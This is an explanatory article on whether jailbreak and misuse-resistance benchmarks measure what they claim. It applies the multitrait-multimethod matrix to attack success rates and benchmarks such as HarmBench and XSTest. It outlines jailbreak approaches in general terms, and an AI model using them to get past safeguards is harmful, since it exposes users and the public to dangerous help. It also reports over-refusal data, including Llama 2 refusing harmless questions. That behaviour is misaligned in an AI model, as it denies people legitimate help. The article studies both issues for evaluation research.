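# Convergent and discriminant validity of jailbreak and misuse-resistance benchmarks

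## What jailbreak and misuse benchmarks measure

Companies that release large language models, which write text in reply to a user's prompt, usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In simple jailbreaks, the user presents the request as role-play or translates it into a language that the safety training barely covered. Automated searches find others by trying thousands of odd strings of characters. Misuse is a broader term for any harmful use of a model by its user, with or without a jailbreak.

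A jailbreak or misuse benchmark measures how often a model helps when researchers send it a fixed list of harmful requests. Many such benchmarks now exist, and a good number name the same harms, such as cybercrime or harassment. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often rank the models rather differently. Psychologists faced this kind of problem decades ago with tests of personality and intelligence, and most of the terms they developed for it also apply to language models.

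### The parts of a score

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

Here LLM(P) is the target model's reply to the prompt, and JUDGE is whatever decides whether that reply fulfills the goal. Under this definition, a text is a jailbreak only relative to a particular model, goal and judge. Changing the judge can turn a success into a failure even if the reply stays the same.

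*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in a benchmark: testers start from a dataset of forbidden prompts, an attack rewrites them, a "victim" model responds, and an evaluation method scores the responses. Many tests skip the attack and send the harmful request unchanged, which shows what a user can get just by asking.

The target is usually a model together with the filters and system prompt (a standing instruction that the user does not see) that a company adds to it. These additions can greatly affect the results. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sent 250 harmless questions to Meta's Llama 2. The model flatly refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so Llama 2 with the prompt and Llama 2 without it are different targets.

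The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases like "I'm sorry", a trained classifier, or another language model that grades the reply. All of these methods make mistakes, and the mistakes differ from one method to another.

Last comes the rule that turns verdicts into a number. The most common is the attack success rate (ASR). For a harmful behaviour y, an attack g and a target model f, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

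$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),y)$$

where the x's are the N prompts that the attack produces, f_T(x) is the model's reply up to a length of T tokens (word fragments), and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one prompt per behaviour, the average over the whole benchmark is simply the share of harmful goals that the attack obtained: 60 successes on 400 behaviours make an ASR of 15%. Even T turns out to matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of reply which testers allowed could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, and earlier papers had not agreed on a length.

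Some rules give partial credit. Souly and colleagues score each reply as

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two terms are marks out of five, which the evaluator rescales to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model does not refuse but gives a vague reply that earns 3 for being specific and 2 for being convincing. The score is (0.5 + 0.25)/2, or 0.375. A judge that only looks for a refusal would count the same reply as a complete success. One number is about whether the model was willing, and the other is also about whether the attacker got anything useful.

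A higher refusal rate on harmful requests means a safer model, as does higher resistance, which is a model's tendency not to give harmful help. A higher ASR means a less safe model.

Comparing attack success rates across papers is risky because so many parts of the set-up vary. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Sometimes the rates come from set-ups too different to compare, and sometimes they measure the property in question poorly.

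### Nine benchmarks

Nine benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature. All of them date from 2023 or 2024, which is old for this field, and the models first tested on them are several generations behind current ones.

AdvBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, appeared in July 2023 alongside a paper on automated attacks. A language model wrote its 520 requests, and they are repetitive; Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours in seven harm categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation. Some come with an image or a passage of background text, so that a search engine would be a poor substitute for the model. HarmBench tested 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. StrongREJECT, from the same month, has 313 prompts in six categories. It includes only prompts with answers that a person could check,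 and it introduced the partial-credit formula above.

JailbreakBench (April 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake-charity business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations illegally. The benchmark also keeps a public archive of attack prompts so that others can rerun them. SORRY-Bench (Xie, Qi and colleagues, June 2024) spreads 440 requests evenly over 44 categories and rewords each in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translation and ciphers. Its judge classifies each reply as either fulfilment or refusal. A reply that opens with an apology still counts as fulfilment if real help follows.

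Two of the nine mainly measure the opposite error, over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest (August 2023) has 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. By May 2024, Cui, Chiang and colleagues considered XSTest too simple because a newer model like Llama-3-70b could handle nearly all of its safe questions (*OR-Bench*, 2024). Their benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 machine-written prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and another 600 toxic prompts to expose models that answer everything.

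WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, not refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024), Li, Pan and colleagues wrote roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, partly to test methods that delete such knowledge from a model. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model would help one, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan or may refuse to try.

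*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, October 2024) tests agents, meaning models that can use tools such as web search or email. It contains 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, in 11 harm categories. An agent gets a high harm score only if it completes the task. When the task is to order a forged passport, the grading program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address, and asked for the passport in the email. The tools are simulated, so the tasks are easier and less realistic than real ones.

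So a "misuse" result may reflect a model's willingness to answer a plain request, its resistance to attack, its knowledge, or its ability to complete a task with tools. These could well be correlated, but that should not be assumed.

### Reliability and validity

A construct is a property that test makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The ability to drive safely is a construct, and a driving exam score measures it indirectly. Resistance to requests for cyber-attack help is also a construct, and the cybercrime items in HarmBench are one attempt to measure it.

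A test is reliable if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. Benchmark scores can vary because a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, or a second judge may read the same answer differently. The XSTest labels were consistent between judges. Two people labelled every reply, and for Llama 2 with its original system prompt they agreed on 96.4% of cases. Their kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93.

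Validity is a harder standard to meet than reliability. A test is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A driving exam made up entirely of road-sign questions could be perfectly reliable and still provide very little evidence of who can park a car. Similarly, two annotators can agree completely that a model refused to answer a list of questions about bombs, but their agreement is no evidence of how the model would respond to a patient attacker with different questions.

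Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct give similar results. A driving exam in city traffic and one in a simulator should rank the same learners in roughly the same order, and two benchmarks of resistance to cyber misuse should do the same for models. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a rank correlation, which is +1 when two tests order the models identically, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and -1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

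Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different constructs give distinguishable results. If a written driving exam ranks learners exactly as a reading test does, perhaps because its questions are wordy, it may be measuring reading ability instead of knowledge of driving. Likewise, if a cybercrime benchmark and a harassment benchmark always rank models identically, their scores are not evidence of two kinds of resistance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) combines convergent and discriminant validity by saying that a test's results should correlate with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those.

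Researchers traditionally test convergent validity by comparing a new test with one that has already been validated, but as Desai and colleagues point out, few if any AI benchmarks have gone through such validation. A weak correlation between two of them is therefore hard to interpret. One or both benchmarks may be bad, or their makers may have had different but reasonable ideas of the harm in question.

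### Where the scores end up

Developers also report benchmark scores when they release models. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, looked at the top 50 models on a popular public leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 releases. Developers reported at least some numerical safety results for 16 of those releases, and for 13 they used at least one open dataset. XSTest, for example, appears in the model card for Claude 3.5. Eleven of the 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, which outsiders cannot check. These counts are more than two years old, but they show how little public evidence there could be for a model's safety.

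The same review covers nine popular evaluation suites, which bundle existing datasets. Together, the suites used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. One of the suites, Stanford's HELM Safety, averages results from several tests into a single "safety" score. Such a score stops separating models once most of them score near the top.

An average can also hide differences in how often failures would occur in actual use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On one benchmark, the model refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (about 81%) and requests about violence and extremism (about 85%). The paper multiplied each failure rate by how common such requests were in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The estimated exposure was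 about 12 in every 1,000 queries for sexual content and about 1 in 1,000 for violence and extremism. The paper acknowledges that these conversations are not a representative sample of all use, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The roughly tenfold gap is still informative, though it does not show which failure would do more damage.

Developers sometimes use a single test to measure a whole concept. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test about social stereotypes, is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In their data, it ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, so a company could report it in good faith as a measure of bias and mostly be telling its customers about reasoning.

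### How seldom benchmark makers show validity

Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of which test abilities such as reasoning or coding. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Some evidence of validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, which is probably a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a gap of a few points between two models was more than chance.

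Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 of the review's papers, and their average agreement, again corrected for chance, was 0.524, well below that of the XSTest annotators. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its broad findings probably still hold, but its exact figures should be treated as approximate.

Yu and colleagues are closer to the subject, since all 210 of their benchmarks are about safety. They too call their counts indicative.

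| Feature of the benchmark | Share of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Covers only risks that researchers already knew and could specify | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, with no follow-up from the user | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction on principled grounds. In the other 174, a rude joke and a nerve-agent recipe can count equally.

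The top rows of the table are especially relevant to convergent validity. If most safety benchmarks send one fixed message and record a pass or a fail, two of them can agree because they share a format, regardless of whether they measure the same harm. Comparing benchmarks is a start, and Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of papers compared theirs with others of the same kind. But a simple comparison cannot show how much of the agreement comes from the format and how much from the harm. To separate the two, researchers need to vary them independently, which is the idea behind the matrix that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959.

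## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix separates construct from method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a union of a trait, their word for the construct, and a method. The method is everything about the measurement that could also appear in a test of another trait, such as the question format or the rater. Both trait and method affect the score. A cybercrime benchmark that searches for stock refusal phrases measures both how readily a model helps with cybercrime and how conventionally it words its refusals. A model that declines in unusual language will look unsafe on this benchmark, and equally unsafe on a harassment benchmark that searches for the same phrases.

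The psychologist Edward Thorndike reported an effect of this kind in 1920, when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He attributed this to a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating, but his main argument was that common sense ruled out so high a correlation. Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to correlate every score with every other. The table of these correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

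### Four kinds of correlation

In psychology, researchers correlate scores across people, but for AI benchmarks they correlate them across models. Each cell of the matrix therefore shows whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. The matrix has four kinds of cell.

| Pair of scores | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability | The same cyber test, run twice |
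| Same trait, different method | Validity (monotrait-heteromethod) | Cyber requests sent plainly, and cyber requests sent with a jailbreak |
| Different trait, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | Cyber and biological requests, both sent plainly |
| Different trait, different method | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Cyber requests sent plainly, and biological requests sent with a jailbreak |

Campbell and Fiske use four criteria to interpret the matrix. The first concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to justify further study. Second, these same-trait correlations should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this criterion. Third, they should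 be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by one method. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. For example, if resistance to biological misuse and resistance to cyber misuse correlate more strongly with each other than with resistance to harassment when testers send plain requests, the same should hold when they use jailbreaks.

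Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske assembled from earlier research showed poor validity. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while peer ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. In another study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview. Much of that correlation probably came from the shared interview method rather than from a general attitude to authority, because the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated at -0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude.

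A better case was the ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists. For assertiveness, the trainees' self-ratings correlated at 0.46 with their teammates' ratings. The assessment staff's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the teammates' ratings, but the staff had seen those ratings before making their own, so the 0.71 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Methods can be more or less independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with a continuum in between. If two jailbreak benchmarks both send one English message and use the same language model as judge, agreement between them is fairly close to reliability, even if different teams wrote the prompts.

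### A worked example with two harms

A simple model shows where these correlations come from. Write a model's score on a test as

$$X = aT + bM + e$$

where T is its resistance to the harm in question, M is its tendency to score well or badly under this method regardless of the harm, and e is noise. Let X, T and M each have a variance of 1 across models, and let T, M and e be uncorrelated with each other. Then a² is the share of the differences in score that comes from the trait, b² is the share that comes from the method, and noise makes up the rest.

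Now take two scores with the same a and b. Multiplying them out and averaging over models removes every term that pairs a trait with a method or with noise, which leaves

$$\text{corr}(X_1, X_2) = a^2\,\text{corr}(T_1,T_2) + b^2\,\text{corr}(M_1,M_2)$$

If both tests measure the same trait, the correlation between the traits is 1, and the same goes for the methods.

Suppose the traits are resistance to biological misuse and resistance to cyber misuse, and that they correlate at 0.5. One method sends a fixed list of prompts and searches the replies for refusal phrases. The other is an adaptive attack that rewrites a request after each refusal, and a language model judges the replies. The two methods are independent, and a higher score on both means a safer model. If trait variance and method variance are both 0.4, the matrix is as follows, with reliabilities in brackets.

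| | Bio, fixed | Cyber, fixed | Bio, adaptive | Cyber, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio, fixed | (0.80) | | | |
| Cyber, fixed | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Bio, adaptive | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Cyber, adaptive | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

In this example, the two harms are distinct and both biological tests measure the same trait equally well, but neither correlation shows this on its own. Someone who had only the fixed-prompt scores might wrongly conclude from their correlation of 0.60 that models have a single, general resistance to misuse. The correlation of 0.40 between the biological scores could likewise lead someone who had only those scores to think that the two biological tests measure different things.

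With trait variance of 0.7 and method variance of 0.1, the picture changes.

| Pair of scores | Formula with independent methods | Trait 0.4, method 0.4 | Trait 0.7, method 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm, same method | a² + b² | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same harm, different method | a² | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Different harm, same method | 0.5a² + b² | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different harm, different method | 0.5a² | 0.20 | 0.35 |

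The tests on the right meet the third criterion (0.70 is more than 0.45) and those on the left fail it. Reliability is 0.80 in both cases, so rerunning the tests would not reveal the problem.

The two methods in the example differ in both the attack and the judge, as is common in practice, so a large method effect could come from either. To find out which, a researcher would have to run each attack with each judge.

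The assumption that the methods are independent is also a strong one. If the methods correlated at 0.5 in the left-hand case, the same-harm correlation would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, even though neither test measured its trait any better. The correlation between scores that share neither harm nor method would also rise by 0.20, from 0.20 to 0.40. The gap between the two correlations would stay at 0.20, which is why Campbell and Fiske prefer to judge a same-trait correlation by how far it exceeds the neighbouring correlations rather than by its size.

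Even the complete matrix can fit more than one explanation. The left-hand figures would be the same in every cell if the two harms were unrelated, trait variance were 0.2, method variance were 0.6 and the methods correlated at one third. A correlation of 0.20 between a fixed-prompt biological test and an adaptive cyber test could therefore mean that the two kinds of resistance are related, or that the two methods share something, perhaps their use of English text.

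Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for about 61% of the systematic variance, while the form and the content of the questions each accounted for much less. The general factor might have been practical know-how or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske called the factor uninterpretable without more distinct traits and more distinct methods.

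### Later statistical versions

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye and thought summary statistics premature. Later psychologists turned the matrix into a factor analysis, which estimates the unseen traits and methods from the correlations and gives each test its own a and b. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the main versions in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. The original version lets all the traits correlate with each other, and all the methods likewise. It is the closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea, but the software often finds no stable solution or returns an impossible one, such as a negative variance.

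The failures are common. Marsh and Bailey fitted this general model to many matrices and got proper solutions for only 24% of the 255 built from real data and 22% of the 180 simulated ones. The model almost never gave a proper solution with small matrices and small samples. Brannick and Spector reanalysed 18 published matrices in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and had estimation problems with all but one.

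Part of the reason is that the two-harm, two-method matrix has only six correlations between different tests, too few to estimate the general model's ten unknowns: four trait weights, four method weights, one correlation between traits and one between methods. *Analysis of Multitrait Multimethod Matrices* gives the minimum for the full model as three traits and three methods, which supply 36 correlations for 24 unknowns. A smaller matrix needs extra assumptions, such as the equal weights and independent methods in the worked example.

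Researchers have therefore simplified the model. Some versions force the methods to be uncorrelated, and others drop one of the method factors. The "correlated uniqueness" model has no method factors and instead lets the unexplained parts of scores correlate when they share a method. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions from it for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods have nothing in common, which would be hard to defend for most pairs of jailbreak benchmarks. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues, experts still do not agree on which version is best.

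### What counts as a method

All of these versions assume that a researcher can tell the trait from the method. Campbell and Fiske thought the distinction depended on the purpose of the test. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, is a nuisance in a questionnaire about politics but the trait of interest to a researcher who studies it. Similarly, in jailbreak testing, a security team may regard resistance to a persistent attacker as the trait it wants to measure, while a researcher who compares harm categories may treat the number of attempts as part of the method.

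Marsh and colleagues use survey data from 18,047 school students to show how much the result can depend on what is treated as the trait and what as the method. Confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with confidence in physics and at 0.35 with seeing mathematics as useful for other goals. If confidence is the trait and the school subject is the method, 0.51 is the validity figure, and the data pass the test because it exceeds 0.35. The data fail if mathematics is the trait, because the validity figure is then 0.35. Marsh and colleagues recommend treating both trait and method as potentially meaningful. That seems right for misuse tests too, and it means that a "method effect" isn't automatically an error.

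Another objection is that a method may not affect all traits alike. *Method Variance* describes a "measure-centric" approach, which Spector developed with Cheryl Gray and Chris Rosen, that challenges the usual view that a shared method makes different traits look more related than they are. For example, a phrase-matching judge might misclassify many replies to cyber requests, because a refusal in a code comment contains no apology, but classify replies to biological requests correctly. In the variance model, a shared method contributes the product of the two tests' b weights to their correlation. If b is large for cyber and zero for biology, that contribution is zero. The judge would then badly distort the cyber scores without producing the inflated correlations that the matrix is supposed to detect.

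Psychologists have not settled what method variance is. More than fifty years after the original paper, Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010) published a panel discussion titled *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* For AI tests, it is probably safer to discuss particular features, such as the judge or the number of attempts, than to treat "method" as one thing.

### Noise, saturation and too few models

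Random noise lowers correlations. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the expected relation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

A true correlation of 0.8 between tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 will appear as about 0.54. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities reverses this effect, which psychologists call the correction for attenuation. The 1934 word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, so its correlation of 0.13 with the peer ratings was bound to be low. The corrected correlation is about 0.27, which is still poor.

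The correction removes noise but leaves method effects in place. In the left-hand case of the worked example, it raises the same-harm correlation from 0.40 to 0.50 and the same-method correlation from 0.60 to 0.75, so the tests still fail. Its accuracy also depends on the reliability estimates. A common shortcut estimates the noise by treating each prompt as an independent coin toss, but Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this predicts, especially for agents.

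Reliability also depends on how much the models really differ, so saturation can lower it. On a benchmark with 400 behaviours, for example, the models' true attack success rates might average 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under the coin-toss assumption, the noise in each score is a little under 2 points, and reliability is about 0.97. If later models average 2%, with a standard deviation of half a point, the noise falls to 0.7 points but is now larger than the differences between models, and reliability drops to about 0.34. A benchmark that once agreed well with others can therefore stop agreeing simply because models have improved, even if its prompts and judge haven't changed.

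*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found examples of this in a comparison of recent models. In some closely ranked pairs, both models had at least 171 correct answers out of 180, and their totals differed by one. Researchers can screen out such benchmarks beforehand. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely outscored the median one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, accepts a benchmark as an anchor only if recent scores on it have a standard deviation of at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

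A narrow choice of models has a similar effect even on a benchmark that is far from saturated. If the chosen models cover only half the usual spread on one test, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.55, assuming a linear relation with even scatter. Campbell and Fiske considered a narrow range a worse hazard when it affects some traits more than others. This could easily happen with misuse tests, for example if all the leading models refused nearly every biological request but differed widely on harassment. Biological tests would then correlate weakly with each other and harassment tests strongly, but neither result would be evidence of the tests' quality.

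The number of models also matters. With 18 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.78, assuming an ordinary correlation and well-behaved data. A rank correlation is usually a little less certain. The interval for 18 models includes both the 0.40 and the 0.60 of the worked example, so 18 models would be too few to tell whether the tests had passed or failed. *BenchBrowser* (2026) used eight models to check convergent validity, and with eight the interval around 0.5 runs from -0.32 to 0.89. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark, which keeps the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1.

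Even a large number of models can mislead, because many of them are closely related. Companies release several sizes of one model with much the same safety training, and outside developers build variants of open models. If 18 models came from six families whose members all behaved identically, there would be only six independent observations, and the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from about -0.52 to 0.93. Real families are less uniform than that. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models come from 31 families, resample whole families when they calculate their confidence intervals. This is sensible, but it can't account for similarities between families that arise when companies train their models on each other's outputs.

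### How the choices of analysts change the agreement

The effect of such choices is visible in real benchmark data. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) collected results from more than 40 benchmarks, mainly of general ability, on over 200 models. The results go up to January 2024, so the models are old, but the paper is about the statistics of comparison, which still apply.

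Researchers usually validate a new benchmark by correlating it with one or two established ones, and the choice of those benchmarks matters a great deal. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, which tests conversation. (Kendall correlation is a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order.) All three benchmarks are supposed to measure similar abilities. A developer could in good faith report strong or middling agreement, depending on which benchmark they chose for comparison.

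The choice of models affected the correlation as much as the choice of comparison benchmark. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower among models of neighbouring rank than among models drawn at random, and Perlitz and colleagues report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. The high correlation in a benchmark's paper may come mostly from its ability to tell strong models from weak ones, so it may not help anyone choosing between leading models.

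The correlation also depends on the statistic used. Pearson correlations, which use scores instead of ranks, were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations on the same data. Yet one earlier paper applied the same cut-off of 0.8 to both score and rank correlations, and another used 0.7 for rank correlations.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow ranges of ability. Together with a cut-off based on the data, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Most of this is good advice, but ten models is a low minimum, since the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from -0.19 to 0.86. The cut-off is also lenient, because a benchmark passes unless its correlation with the reference is more than one standard deviation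 below the average for its peers. If those correlations followed a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks would pass, however weak the overall agreement was.

Averaging benchmarks cancels out noise, but it cancels out method effects only if the benchmarks use different methods, a limit that matters more for jailbreak tests. An average of ten benchmarks that all send fixed prompts and search for refusal phrases would be very stable, but it would still measure resistance and phrasing combined.

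### Why AI benchmarks do not fill the matrix

To fill the matrix, researchers must measure every trait with every method. But each published benchmark has its own prompts, attack, counting rule and judge, so two benchmarks usually differ in all of these at once. The harms are also often defined too loosely to match those in one benchmark to those in another. For these reasons, Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to existing benchmarks instead of filling a complete matrix.

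Some benchmarks contain a partial multitrait-multimethod matrix. HarmBench runs many attacks on the same harm categories, and SORRY-Bench rewords the same requests in many ways, so either could supply correlations for the same harm under different attacks or wordings. However, all the cells within each benchmark would share one team's prompts, and SORRY-Bench has only ten original requests per category, which makes its scores noisy.

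A full design is feasible. *EviDial* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind AI predictions of depression, crossed nine symptoms with five protocols. Its correlations are across people, not models, and its scores record whether each symptom could be assessed. The same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol, so the third criterion is comfortably met. But both correlations were much higher in the Chinese-language data (0.84 and 0.51) than in the English-language data (0.55 and 0.05). The data in the two languages also came from different sources and instruments, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Pooling very different groups of AI models could hide a similar gap.

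For misuse tests, the judge would be the easiest method to vary. Researchers can save the replies to a fixed set of prompts and rescore them with any number of judges. Changing the judge takes more work with an adaptive attack, because the judge's verdicts often guide the attack, in which case a new judge requires a new run.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models. The matrix has three traits (alignment, pluralism and robustness) and four methods (a direct question, a paraphrase, another language and an assigned persona). Its cells contain the names of metrics, and the paper reports no correlations across models. The matrix is therefore still a plan, which can't support the paper's claims that the framework "proves" something about a model's abilities.

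The plan has its own problems. It defines robustness by how far a model's answers move when the wording, language or persona changes. That makes robustness a measure of the method effect, so the matrix can't also separate robustness from method. Sakhawat and colleagues describe their traits as independent, yet they cite a correlation of -0.41 between political slant and pluralism, which fall under different traits. They also describe a model that understands an idiom in English but not in Bengali as failing discriminant validity. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a failure of convergence, because the same trait has come out differently under two methods. The framework also excludes computer code, which makes up much of what a cyber-misuse benchmark collects.

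Without a filled matrix, researchers compare pairs of benchmarks, usually both unvalidated. Agreement between two such benchmarks doesn't validate either, since it may come only from a shared method. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for disagreement: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. A low correlation fits all three, so researchers need other evidence to choose among them. They can, for example, include models whose resistance is already known. A model whose safety training researchers have deliberately removed should score near the bottom of any resistance test. If it scores in the middle, the benchmark has a problem, whatever its correlations with other benchmarks.

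### Constructs made of unlike parts

Whether the trait is a single thing needs more attention for safety than for most abilities. Campbell and Fiske's reasoning fits constructs that psychologists call reflective, where one underlying property produces all the measurements. A fever raises the reading on every working thermometer, so if thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty. A composite construct is instead made up of the things being measured. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and skin colour. These signs need not correlate, and dropping skin colour because it correlated poorly with the rest would make the score more consistent but a worse check of the baby's health.

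"Misuse resistance" may well be a composite of separate traits. A company could train a model thoroughly against biological requests and pay little attention to harassment, so there is no strong reason to expect resistance to one to correlate with resistance to the other. An overall score would still be a useful summary of how much protection the model offers. But two such scores could disagree simply because one benchmark contains more biology requests and the other more harassment requests, even if neither is flawed.

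This can't excuse every low correlation. Two tests of resistance to the same narrow kind of request, such as writing phishing emails, should still agree if both are valid. If a benchmark's makers intend a composite, they have to justify which parts they chose and how they weighted them, because correlations between the parts can't justify those choices. Readers therefore need to know what each benchmark counts as part of the harm before they can interpret a weak correlation between two benchmarks.

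## Whether two benchmarks mean the same harm, and what their prompts share

Many benchmarks have a category called cybercrime or something similar, but each team decides what belongs in it. One team might collect requests for working malware, while another collects questions about how phishing works. A model that refuses to write malware but freely explains phishing would look safe on the first benchmark and unsafe on the second, even if both teams did careful work.

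### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a precise account of what two benchmarks would need to have in common. They borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security, where it means a description of what an attacker wants and can do. Their "probabilistic threat model" for jailbreaking has three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

Here s is the ideal success criterion, which equals 1 if a reply really is the kind of behaviour the testers want to prevent and 0 otherwise. If harm means a breach of company policy, s is the verdict an expert on the policy would reach. The distribution 𝒟 covers all the harmful goals the testers care about, with more weight on some. The conditions 𝒞 are the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether they can practise on the target model or must prepare on a different one.

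In the simplest case, where the attacker sends a request once and unaltered, the testers want to know

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P), P) = 1\,\right]$$

where L(P) is the model's reply to the request P. This is the chance that a request drawn at random from the harmful goals gets a truly harmful reply. Nobody can observe it directly. A benchmark replaces s with a judge, 𝒟 with a fixed list of prompts, and 𝒞 with whatever attacks its makers ran. The ASR is then an estimate of α, and each of these replacements can bias it.

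Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would not meet this condition, however many patients it had.

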